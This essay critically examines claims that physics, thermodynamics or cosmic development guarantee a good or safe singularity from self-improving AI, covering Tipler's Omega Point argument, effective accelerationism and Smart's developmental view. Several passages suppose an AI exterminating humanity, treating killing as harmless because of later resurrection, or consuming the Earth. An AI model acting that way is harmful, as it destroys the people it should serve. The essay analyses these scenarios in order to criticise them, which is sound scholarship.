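# Whether natural laws can ground ethics or safety for self-improving AI

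## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argued that the known laws of physics make a good singularity inevitable. A singularity, in this debate, is a rapid rise from human-level to far greater intelligence, driven by AI systems designing better ones. Other writers have reached similar conclusions from thermodynamics, evolution or the nature of rational thought. All of them claim that regularities in nature will make a self-improving AI (one that can design better versions of itself or better successors) good, or at least safe for humans, whatever its builders do. Critics reply that such arguments predict too little, predict the opposite, or wrongly infer what ought to happen from what happens in nature.

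### The intelligence explosion

Tipler was commenting on *The Singularity*, in which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out a short argument by the statistician I. J. Good premise by premise. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published more than twenty responses to the paper in two special issues.

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers explains why the process would repeat. Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent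 than the best they could design. Since humans were able to design the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

In Chalmers's version three premises lead to superintelligence:

1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. (He writes simply "AI".)
2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
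3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Chalmers regarded both timescales as cautious. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a decision by humans or machines that a singularity would be bad and should be prevented.

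Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people build AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as machine learning, then extending it should yield better AI. Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the first special issue reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted that extending any of the methods Chalmers proposed would do so.

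The argument depends most on its third premise, which assumes that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. According to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought that the gains might shrink instead. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, on any chosen scale, intelligence grows without limit. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so Good's reasoning alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

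Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would take place within four years. Chalmers points out that physics forbids this, since relativity, quantum mechanics and finite energy all set limits, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

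In Chalmers's argument, natural laws mainly set an upper limit on the explosion, and they also give a reason to think that a brain can be copied. They do not guarantee that the explosion will happen, let alone that it will go well. He lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results. Tipler's thesis is stronger on both counts, since "inevitable" rules out defeaters and "good" rules out the bad results on Chalmers's list. Tipler is claiming a guarantee, which is a conclusion that holds in every case its premises cover. A tendency would be a weaker claim because it allows exceptions.

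### How far AI improves AI now

When Chalmers wrote, self-improving AI was hypothetical. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a measurable part of the work of building their successors.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tracks how much of its research and development AI performs. Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while humans oversee it. On November 5 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings from eleven weeks with the company's internal data. METR found that the models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from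 AI* (2026). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that share uncertain. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives a slightly different picture. It reports that improvement in how well the company's base models predict text accelerated steeply during 2026. It attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The two findings concern different companies and measures, so they need not conflict, but they make it hard to put a single number on the feedback that Good described.

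*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a more controlled test, which gave AI models eight open-ended research problems of the kind that arise in building AI. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried them out. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt at each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Whether the models' progress looks like an explosion depends on the measure. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, measured without regard to computing time, had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 and showed no acceleration.

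Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, so the self-improvement loop is running, but with people still in it. The laboratories seem to have kept the choice of problems for people. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge research ideas, cites a METR assessment of four leading developers that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

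### Prediction, evaluation and motive

None of these figures is evidence about whether a singularity would be good. Writers on the subject often fail to separate three claims: a prediction that a certain outcome will happen, an evaluation that the outcome is good, and a claim about motives, that the AI will care about what is good. Tipler makes all three in the abstract of his paper. He claims that the laws of physics imply the singularity will happen, that it is good because life of any sort can survive only if the singularity happens, and that an ethical system "built into science and rationality itself" will keep AIs from destroying humanity.

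A prediction, an evaluation and a claim about motive can each be true when the other two are false. Suppose someone says that a self-improving AI will build a dam that brings water to a dry city, that the dam will be a good thing, and that the AI cares about the people of the region. Only the prediction is true if the AI builds the dam to cool its own computers and the reservoir floods a valley whose people lose more than the city gains. Only the evaluation is true if the dam would do far more good than harm, but the AI has no interest in anyone's welfare and never builds it. Only the claim about motive is true if the AI does care about the people, works out that the dam would do more harm than good, and so doesn't build it.

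The valley matters because an outcome is usually good for someone, and an evaluation that leaves out for whom is incomplete. Tipler's case for the goodness of the singularity is about life "of any sort". On Awret's account of the argument, Tipler expects the universe to contract, and biological life would not survive the heat and pressure. Sturdier AI would survive, or human minds that had been uploaded (copied onto computers). Even if every step of the physics is correct, it leaves open whether this outcome would be good for human beings.

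Calling an AI safe for humans is a prediction about what will happen to them, and it can be true even if the AI doesn't care about them. Chalmers discusses two ways designers could get a good result. They could give an AI the right values, or they could confine it, for instance to a simulated world from which it cannot act on the real one. Only the first concerns the AI's motives. Tipler holds that the ethics built into rationality would restrain AIs "even if they wished" to destroy humanity. This wording is odd, because it sounds more like a barrier than benevolence. A benevolent AI could also do great harm by mistake.

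### Facts, values and goals

Predictions are a kind of descriptive claim. A descriptive claim is about what is, was or will be the case; a normative claim is about what is good or what someone ought to do. "The AI will build the dam" is descriptive, and "the dam is good" is normative. The motive claim combines a descriptive claim, that an AI pursues human welfare, with a normative one, that human welfare is the right thing to pursue. One might investigate the first by studying the AI, but no such study will settle the second. Physics and biology supply descriptive claims. Many philosophers hold that no normative conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises, a thesis known as the is-ought gap. Tipler rejects this thesis and calls the distinction between values and facts "nonsense".

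The natural laws at issue are regularities that scientists find, such as those of thermodynamics or natural selection, and they describe what happens. The "natural law" of moral theology and jurisprudence is instead a set of norms that people can supposedly discover by reason but can still disobey.

The word "intelligence" can lead people to assume that a machine far more intelligent than us would also be better than us. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) point out that people tend to associate intelligence with other good qualities and to think of the intelligent as less likely to be dishonest or unreliable. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, AI researchers usually mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, whatever the goals may be. Their example is a machine that aims to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. High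 intelligence in this sense means that the machine will produce a great many paperclips. It does not by itself mean that the machine will be honest while doing so, or that it will ever decide there are enough.

Making paperclips is a final goal for this machine, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. Getting steel and electricity is an instrumental goal, meaning one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Either kind of goal can produce the same behaviour. For example, a machine might keep its promises because it values honesty, or because nobody will trade with it if it is known to cheat. These motives lead to different behaviour only when the machine would benefit from cheating. In the motive claim, to "care about what is good" means to have good outcomes among one's final goals.

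The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a paperclip maximiser could be extremely intelligent. The rival hypothesis of moral convergence is that sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same correct moral values. Defining intelligence as skill in achieving goals does not settle which is right, because minds above a certain level of skill might still always revise their goals in the same direction. Chalmers calls these outlooks Humean, where values are largely independent of intelligence, and Kantian, where reason can revise them. Awret reports that Chalmers and most AI researchers lean towards the Humean view, but he finds a Kantian element in Tipler, who holds that an AI must be honest to do good science.

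### The families of argument

Arguments that natural laws will make AI good or safe fall into five families, according to where they start. Cosmological arguments, of which Tipler's is the boldest, start from the fate of the universe and what life would need to last. Thermodynamic arguments start from energy and entropy (roughly, a measure of disorder) and treat advanced AI as the next stage in a long growth of complexity. Both kinds begin with predictions and still have to show that what they predict is good.

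Arguments from selection are about motives. Natural selection is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Writers who apply it to machines disagree about the result, with some expecting it to favour moral machines and others selfish ones. Arguments from self-preservation start from a single AI that has reason to stay in existence, and infer that it will treat humans well because it needs them or has something to fear from them. Its good conduct would then be instrumental. Arguments from rationality hold that a mind that reasons well enough will see what is right and act on it. Of the five kinds of argument, only these require the orthogonality thesis to be false.

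## The claim that cosmology requires a good singularity

Tipler's conclusion about AI comes from his Omega Point theory of how the universe ends. When he presented the theory to a wide public in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he only worked out what would have to be true if intelligent life survived to the end of time. He later came to believe he could use quantum mechanics, general relativity and the second law of thermodynamics to prove that it will survive. His 2012 paper on the singularity applies this argument to AI. If the laws of physics require intelligent machines at the end of time, somebody must build them at some point.

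### The argument step by step

Tipler has given versions of the proof in several places, among them *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) and an essay for general readers, *From 2100 to the End of Time*. Together with Chalmers's summary of the 2012 paper, they yield the following argument:

1. Quantum mechanics is unitary. This means that the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time, past and future, so information never disappears.
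2. Black holes slowly radiate away their energy, as the physicist Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s. Energy can leave a black hole but information cannot. If a black hole evaporated completely, the information about whatever had fallen into it would be gone, which would violate unitarity.
3. Black holes exist, and they would all evaporate if the universe lasted forever. The universe must therefore end first, within about 10⁶⁴ years. According to general relativity, it can do so only by collapsing. (Physicists call the end point of the collapse a singularity too, but this has nothing to do with AI.)
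4. The second law says that the entropy of the universe cannot decrease. Another law, the Bekenstein bound, limits how much entropy a system of a given size and energy can have. As the universe shrank to nothing, this limit would fall to zero and force the entropy down with it, unless the universe had no event horizons. An event horizon is a boundary from beyond which no signal can ever arrive.
5. A universe without event horizons must be closed, meaning that its volume is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a sphere with one more dimension. It must also end in a single point, the Omega Point. To get there it has to pass through an endless series of "Kasner crushings", in which space contracts more strongly in one direction than in others and the direction keeps changing. These allow light to cross the whole universe again and again.
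6. The probability that an unguided universe would collapse in this way is zero. Only intelligent life could steer it, so intelligent life must be present right up to the end.
7. Carbon-based life could not survive so close to the end. The intelligence must therefore be artificial.

The Bekenstein bound limits the information an object can hold to about 10⁴³ bytes times its mass in kilograms times its size in metres. A two-metre-tall person who weighs 100 kilograms could thus hold at most 2 × 10⁴⁵ bytes. In a collapse with event horizons, the entropy can be at most a constant times R², where R is the radius of the universe, so the limit falls to zero as the universe shrinks to nothing. Without event horizons, Tipler argues, the energy released by the collapse grows faster than the universe shrinks. The product of energy and size then rises without limit, and so does the amount of information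 the universe can hold.

The steering is possible because the collapse is chaotic, so tiny causes have large effects. Tipler compares it to flying a modern fighter jet, which engineers make unstable on purpose so that small corrections by its computers turn it quickly. In *Anyone for eternity*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher John Leslie likens the collapsing universe to a wobbling jelly. Tipler's future engineers would exaggerate the wobbles and draw energy from them. With unlimited energy, their computers could run ever faster and have infinitely many experiences in the finite time that remained, and in this sense life would last forever.

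### Whether black holes destroy information

The whole argument depends on the claim that the complete evaporation of a black hole would violate unitarity. The astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler at a conference that many physicists, including himself, did not accept this. Tipler replied that they still had to explain how the information gets out, and that every explanation except his own adds new laws to physics. His explanation is that an Omega Point universe has no event horizons, so whatever falls into a black hole becomes visible again before the universe ends.

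This reply shows at most that an Omega Point universe is one possible solution. Tipler and four co-authors had claimed no more than that in *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* (2000), which concludes that the actual universe "may indeed be" of this kind. Most specialists now expect that the information leaves with the radiation. Hawking accepted in 2004 that evaporation preserves information, and calculations since 2019 have strengthened the case for it, although physicists still disagree about how the information escapes. If it does escape, a universe that lasts forever breaks no law, and the rest of Tipler's argument has no support.

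Timing is also a difficulty, because small black holes evaporate sooner than large ones. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) gives the example of a black hole of about 500 million tonnes, whose lifetime equals the present age of the universe, 13.8 billion years. The conflict with unitarity would arise earlier, at the Page time, which for this black hole was about 10.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Astronomers have not found any black holes this small. But if the early universe produced one slightly lighter, it has already evaporated, and a future collapse would come too late to prevent what Tipler says cannot happen.

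### Whether the universe will collapse

In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They call whatever causes this "dark energy". The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space. If it is positive and nothing ever cancels it, the universe will expand forever. The philosopher Graham Oppy wrote in *Colonising the Galaxies* (1999) that Tipler's theory was false if the astronomers' consensus was correct.

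Tipler had predicted an acceleration in his book, but he expected it to happen while the universe was contracting. He called this "the worst mistake of my life" in an interview with the science writer John Horgan, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024). He still believed that the universe would collapse. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* (2001), he reasoned that the acceleration must stop because endless acceleration would let black holes evaporate.

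By 2007 Tipler had proposed a way for intelligent life to make the universe collapse. On his account, the universe accelerates because it contains more matter than antimatter, which keeps the Higgs field (the field that gives particles their mass) from settling into its state of lowest energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7% of its mass as energy, so he expects our descendants to look for a better fuel and find a way to convert matter into energy completely. As they use matter up, the Higgs field will settle, the dark energy will cancel out and the universe will collapse. But matter has to disappear everywhere, and our descendants will never be able to travel further than about 10 billion light years. Tipler concludes that the laws of physics require other intelligent species to exist beyond that distance and do the same. Leslie reports that Tipler had argued in his 1994 book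 that there were probably no extraterrestrials.

In the book, the universe was going to collapse, and life had to cope with it. After this revision, the universe will collapse only if living things on a cosmic scale all choose the same fuel. Tipler infers that they will, because otherwise a law of physics would fail. But anyone who doubts that they will can just as well infer that one of his premises is false. The editor's note to a lecture he gave in 2005, published in Tipler and Kurzweil (2006), *The Physics of Immortality, Threats to Terran Society, & Self-Replicating Nanotechnology*, even describes rescuing the universe as a choice that people face.

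In *But We Shall All Be Changed* (2009), Tipler wrote that he had "grave doubts" that humanity would develop the technology, because too few students were taking up physics and engineering and birth rates were falling. He ended the piece "cautiously optimistic". This uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a proof that the outcome is inevitable, because if the laws of physics require the technology, a shortage of physics students cannot prevent it.

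Since 2025 a collapse has looked somewhat less far-fetched, for reasons unrelated to Tipler's. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times, and its first three years of data suggest that dark energy may be changing. The evidence is still below five sigma, the the conventional threshold for a discovery. The DESI data alone reach 2.3 sigma, according to the Czech news report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* (Centrum.cz). Adding measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe raises this to 3.1, and adding data on exploding stars gives between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the catalogue. A 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026). Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating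 the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports that the expansion is still accelerating, and Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) calls a collapse a "remote possibility". DESI's analysis of its full five years of data should appear in 2027.

Even if dark energy is weakening, the universe need not collapse. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* notes that if dark energy's density falls towards zero but stays positive, the universe still lasts forever. It collapses only if the density becomes sufficiently negative. In one model where this happens, the best-fitting values give the universe a total lifetime of about 35 billion years. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits another such model to recent data and finds that a negative cosmological constant matches the data better. *Impact of a negative cosmological constant on the reconstruction of dark energy* (2026) notes that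 a negative constant is compatible with the acceleration seen today because a second, positive component can outweigh it for now.

Whether the universe eventually collapses can depend on very small differences. In a model from *Crunching, Bouncing, and Cyclical Cosmologies from Dark Sector Interactions* (2026), dark energy gradually turns into dark matter. The universe expands forever if the strength of this interaction is 0.724 and collapses if it is 0.728.

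A collapse of this sort would not save Tipler's argument, because it would happen whatever living things did, and it might even refute him. He claims in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* that universes with a negative cosmological constant can be ruled out. He also infers from the collapse that the universe is closed, but *Crunching, Bouncing, and Cyclical Cosmologies* gives a condition under which a flat universe collapses too.

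### Whether the steering requires AI

Tipler himself accepts that if the universe is closed and will collapse, nearly every possible collapse would have event horizons. He concludes that something must steer the universe away from them. But one of the laws he relies on could instead stop holding under such extreme conditions. He told Horgan that almost all the computing would take place when the universe was smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Many physicists expect current theories to break down at that scale. Tipler thinks they still apply, but he is extrapolating far beyond anything anyone has tested.

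It is also unclear what the machines would be made of. Oppy quotes the cosmologist George Ellis, who objected that the rising temperature would break up molecules, then atoms and finally nuclei, so that nothing could store or process information reliably. Tipler expects future engineers to find a material that would withstand the heat. They may, but a proof that they must succeed cannot assume that such a material exists.

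Chalmers says he lacks the expertise to judge the physics, though he expects most physicists to question several of the premises. He himself objects to the inference from steering to a singularity. Carbon-based life might not survive near the end, but natural life based on something else might, and it could do the steering. As far as he can see, Tipler also has not ruled out that an AI at or below human-level intelligence could do it.

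Tipler partly answers the second objection in his earlier papers. Removing the event horizons takes infinitely many interventions, and the universe keeps becoming more complex, so whoever steers it has to know more and more. This would seem to rule out an AI that never exceeds the human level. But it doesn't establish a singularity, because intelligence need not rise rapidly. A civilisation that improved its machines very slightly every thousand years would have plenty of time. Chalmers concludes that even if the physics is sound, it requires only some intelligence that is not carbon-based. He grants that this would still be a strong result.

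### What would follow for humans

If every step of the argument is correct, there will be intelligence near the end of time, but the argument doesn't establish who will build it, when, or what will have become of humanity by then. A future in which a self-improving AI kills everyone in 2080, spreads through the galaxy and eventually steers the collapse would meet all of Tipler's conditions. So would one in which a pandemic wipes out humanity before it has built any such AI, and another species in our part of the universe begins to spread a billion years later and eventually steers the collapse.

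Tipler calls the singularity good because life needs it to survive, which assumes that survival is good no matter what survives. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* he treats "life" near the end of time as equivalent to "intelligent computers", so on his terms life would survive even if only the computers did. He wrote of humanity's distant descendants in 2007, "We do not know whether they will be good or bad by our standards." He was sure only that they would not be *Homo sapiens*.

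Another problem with the inference is that something can be necessary for a good result and still be a disaster for some of the people it affects. For example, a dry city may need a dam that floods a valley where other people live. To show that the singularity would be good for humans, Tipler would have to show that humans would not be like the people in the valley.

Some of what Tipler says suggests that they are. The 2007 paper compares expanding intelligent life to "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain", which would include the Earth. He argues that no government could stop the expansion and that none should, because any limit on the use of matter would doom life to extinction. He is much more reassuring in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), where he says that AIs will have no reason to fight humans, because humans need a thin layer around one small planet while AIs can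 live anywhere. They will leave the Earth "and never look back". Humans who want to join them can become "downloads", his word for uploaded people, and eventually everyone will have to, because the Sun is going to destroy the Earth.

Nothing in the physics requires AIs to use distant matter before they use the Earth, and the first AIs will be on Earth. The Sun will not engulf the Earth for about six billion years, and an AI might find a use for it long before then.

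### Whether later minds would bring people back

Tipler told Horgan that superhuman AIs could exterminate humanity if they wished. This did not worry him, because the AIs would know that they could resurrect people later, so to them it would only be "putting us on ice". The claim that they could exterminate humanity seems to contradict the abstract of his 2012 paper, where a rational ethics prevents them from doing so even if they wish to.

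The resurrection would be a computer simulation. Tipler calculates that 10⁴⁵ bytes would be enough to simulate any human perfectly, and 10¹²³ bytes enough to simulate the whole visible universe. If a person's records had been lost, future beings could simulate every possible version of the visible universe, which would take 10^(10¹²³) bytes. All these figures are negligible for a computer of unlimited capacity.

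Tipler holds that a perfect simulation of a person is that person. Oppy replies that it is only a representation, just as a perfect description of flesh and blood contains no flesh or blood. Many philosophers would disagree with Oppy because they think a mind is a pattern that could run on different materials. Another of his objections does not depend on whether they are right. He imagines robot duplicates of himself, perhaps one for every minute of his life. He argues that they cannot all be him, and he sees no particular reason to care about them. He takes the same view of simulations, even conscious ones.

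The information may not be available either. Leslie points out that much of it gets thoroughly scrambled, for instance whenever light scatters. Simulating every possible history would avoid this problem, but if perfect simulations are real people, as Tipler believes, the result would be awful, because it would create every possible life, including all the wretched ones that nobody has ever had to live.

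Leslie finds several reasons in *The Physics of Immortality* why future engineers might reconstruct the lives of the dead. They might need detailed knowledge of the past to steer the universe, they might enjoy acquiring it, or they might want to make up for our present miseries. Only the need to steer has any connection with the laws of physics, and Leslie doubts it, because nudging large asteroids would be a more practical way to exploit chaos. Oppy cannot see what reason the owners of the computers would have.

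Tipler gave Horgan a moral answer, that anyone who kills a person and is able to resurrect them is obliged to resurrect them. That may be true, but people often fail to meet their obligations, and the laws of physics do not force them to. Tipler once seemed to accept something like this, since one of the claims Oppy collects from the 1994 book is that no one can derive an imperative sentence from a declarative one.

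The prospect of resurrection could even make an AI more dangerous. If it believed death was temporary, it would have less reason to avoid killing people in its way. It could act on that belief this century, but the computers that are supposed to resurrect the dead would not exist until close to the end of time, if ever.

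## Arguments from energy, entropy and cosmic development

Arguments from thermodynamics rely on how matter behaves when energy flows through it, which physicists can study now, whereas Tipler's argument relies on what will happen near the end of time. A flame, a hurricane and a bacterium all keep their form only while energy passes through them. Some writers regard civilisation as a larger system of this kind and advanced AI as the next one. They conclude that the growth of intelligence is good, or at least that nobody needs to restrain it.

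### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement to advance technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), it has become popular in Silicon Valley, and accelerationist ideas now influence how AI develops. Its founders explained its basis in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They claim that life arose through "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. As they interpret it, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy. They treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as cases of this process, which they want people to speed up.

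England built on a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* illustrates it with a billiard table. Friction brings the balls to rest and warms the cloth. The laws of mechanics also allow the reverse, in which the atoms of the cloth happen to push in unison and set the balls rolling, but this is extremely unlikely. Crooks showed that if the forward process adds entropy ΔS to the surroundings, its reversal is less probable by a factor of e^ΔS.

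Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this to compare two possible futures of the same system, which can be called A and B. The system exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature while an outside force does work on it. With some simplifying assumptions, they obtained

ln(p_A / p_B) = Δ ln Ω + ln(r_A / r_B) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where Δ means the value for A minus the value for B, and

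- p is the probability of reaching that outcome in a given time;
- Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as that outcome;
- r is the probability of returning to the start if someone reversed every motion and ran the outside force backwards;
- Ψ is the average heat given off along the way, divided by the temperature;
- Φ is a correction for how much that heat varies from one run to the next.

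Suppose that A and B differ only in heat, and that Ψ is larger by 3 for A. Then A is e³ (about 20) times as likely as B. e/acc relies on this exponential. But suppose that higher barriers also separate A from the starting point, so that r is e⁵ times smaller for A. The right-hand side becomes 3 − 5 = −2, and A is about one-seventh as likely as B.

Crooks's result gives a reason to expect this kind of offset. The more heat a process gives off, the less probable its reversal is compared with the process itself. Extra heat may therefore mean that A is easier to reach, or only that it is harder to undo. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes a similar objection: a path that absorbs work is more likely than the same path in reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point. Perunov and colleagues themselves doubted whether the formula could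 be useful, because finding the reversal probabilities requires knowing the rate of every possible transition, and they wrote that with those rates one might as well run a full simulation.

In an exchange with his critic Brian Miller in *Hot Wired*, England explained that the formula does not imply that a likely outcome must have absorbed an exceptional amount of work. He compared this to water, where low energy favours ice and high entropy favours vapour, but which one forms depends on the temperature. He added that the formula concerns the energy absorbed on the way to an outcome and leaves open how much the final state will absorb.

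The founders' reading fails on this second point, because it needs the final state to be a civilisation that consumes more and more. Simulations by England and his colleagues have given mixed results. Miller describes a model of 25 reacting chemicals that often settled into states where the outside driving was extremely strong. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* cites another toy model of a chemical reaction, in which the final states absorbed less work than the earlier ones. England thinks living things show both effects, since they are good at harvesting energy and at keeping it from shaking them apart.

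Physicists are still testing dissipative adaptation in simple models, such as the quantum system in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026). The founders use a link between dissipation and reproduction to explain why life replicates, but that link is disputed. *Hierarchical Autocatalytic Systems as a Bridge between Maximum Entropy Production and Bayesian* (2026) reports the physicist Artemy Kolchinsky's argument that no universal relation connects how much heat replicators give off with how fast they grow and decay. Even the claim that nature maximises entropy production is ambiguous. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) points out that one has to specify whether this means the entropy produced inside a structure, in the energy source that drives it, or in everything together.

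*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation but notes that it applies only where an outside force supplies fresh energy. The Sun does this for the Earth, but as far as anyone knows, nothing does it for the universe as a whole. Even on Earth, life makes little difference to how much energy is dissipated. Sunlight ends up as heat and radiates into space whether it strikes a leaf or bare soil. Mercury has no life, yet it takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth, because it is smaller but closer to the Sun.

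If the aim were to produce entropy, life would be a poor way to do it. Supermassive black holes contain more than 20 orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars combined. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so dropping nutrients into one produces far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria.

### From dissipation to acceleration

Near the beginning, the *Notes* describe matter capturing free energy and turning it into entropy, but by the end they describe civilisations capturing free energy and turning it into "utility". Entropy here is mostly waste heat, whereas utility is something worth having. The founders added that value themselves, since England's formula has no term to distinguish a hospital from a bonfire that gives off the same amount of heat.

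The founders of e/acc describe it as following the "will of the universe". *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* replies that a person who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can slow AI down, then they can resist the tendency the founders describe, and they need a reason to go along with it. The founders' reason is that the tendency exists, but that alone does not show that people should follow it (the is-ought gap). Until recently it was also natural for a large share of children to die before adulthood, and people were right to change that.

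The founders also draw on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, average fitness changes faster when fitness varies more within a population. They conclude that regulation slows progress because it reduces variety. But fitness is only the expected number of copies a variant leaves, so the same reasoning would also justify a wide variety of computer viruses.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes the argument more bluntly. Its answer to whether computing should stop growing is "an unequivocal no", on the grounds that growth is a physical imperative and "static equilibrium is synonymous with death". This confuses two kinds of equilibrium. A body in thermodynamic equilibrium with its surroundings is dead, but an adult who has stopped growing is not in that kind of equilibrium and can live for decades on a steady supply of food. A society that stopped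 building data centres would be like the adult. Living things also depend on limits to growth, because cells that grow without them cause cancer.

Even if all these steps worked, humans would have little reason to feel reassured. The *Notes* say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life and that intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars. They add that we need not worry about machines without consciousness, because they would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. Nothing in England's work supports this, as consciousness does not appear in his formula either.

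England objected to an earlier attempt to draw large conclusions from his research. A character in Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017) suggests that the theory of a physicist named Jeremy England could make religion obsolete. The real England responded in a Wall Street Journal column, which a mailing list member reposted in the thread *Proofs of God?*. He wrote that physics is useful for talking about the world, but "it can never address everything that needs to be said ...".

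Others have drawn the opposite advice from thermodynamics. The philosopher Clément Vidal, in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), traces "thermodynamical ethics" back to the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who urged people in 1912 not to waste free energy. The nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas later proposed that living beings should minimise the total entropy of the universe. On this view, killing is wrong because it destroys an organisation of trillions of cells, and burning a library is wrong because it destroys knowledge. These verdicts are more attractive than the will of the universe, but their appeal comes from the examples. Killing a tiger also destroys trillions of cells, and so does curing a patient of a large tumour. If people can use the second law of thermodynamics to support both maximising and minimising entropy production, their choice between the two must rest on something else.

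### Cosmic development

Vidal and the futurist John Smart founded a research community in 2008 to study the universe as something that both evolves and develops. In biology, evolution is experimental and hard to predict, whereas development reliably turns an embryo into an adult. Identical twins differ in many small, unpredictable ways, but both pass predictably through childhood and puberty. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, suggests that the cosmos also has predictable stages, in which life leads to intelligence and intelligence leads to machines more capable than any organism. He believes that such "postbiological" life is inevitable on Earth-like planets and will be more ethical and empathic than biological life could ever be.

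Smart argues that natural selection ultimately advances networks, rather than individuals or groups, and that a complex network holds together only if its members restrain themselves. He concludes that ethics and empathy grow as networks become more complex. He cites histories that find a long-term decline in violence or a growth in self-restraint, including Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and Norbert Elias's *The Civilizing Process*, which covers Europe from about 800 to 1900. He also compares societies to organisms, which become more stable and predictable as they mature.

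The histories are real evidence, though scholars dispute them, and Smart accepts that Pinker overlooked how peaceful some earlier periods were. But they all concern humans, and humans who cheat or attack their neighbours also need them for food, company and protection. An AI that could do without people would not be under the same pressure to cooperate, so a trend among humans is a weak basis for predicting how such an AI would treat people.

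The comparison with organisms is even weaker. A reader of Smart's essay objected that he might be seeing survivorship bias, because embryos with serious defects die early and the adults who remain look stable. Smart answered that mature organisms also have regulatory systems that actively keep them stable. That is true, but stability does not imply goodness, since a tyrant may become more predictable with age without becoming any kinder.

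Embryos develop reliably because they come from a long line of ancestors that survived and reproduced. For the universe to develop in this sense, it would need ancestors too. Smart mentions that several cosmologists believe universes reproduce. In Lee Smolin's theory, the best known of these, universes reproduce through black holes, so selection would favour universes that contain many of them. Smart speculates that advanced civilisations might gather in regions like black holes and perhaps create the next universe. Even then, selection would favour kindness only if kind civilisations were better at making universes than ruthless ones, and nobody has any evidence on whether they would be.

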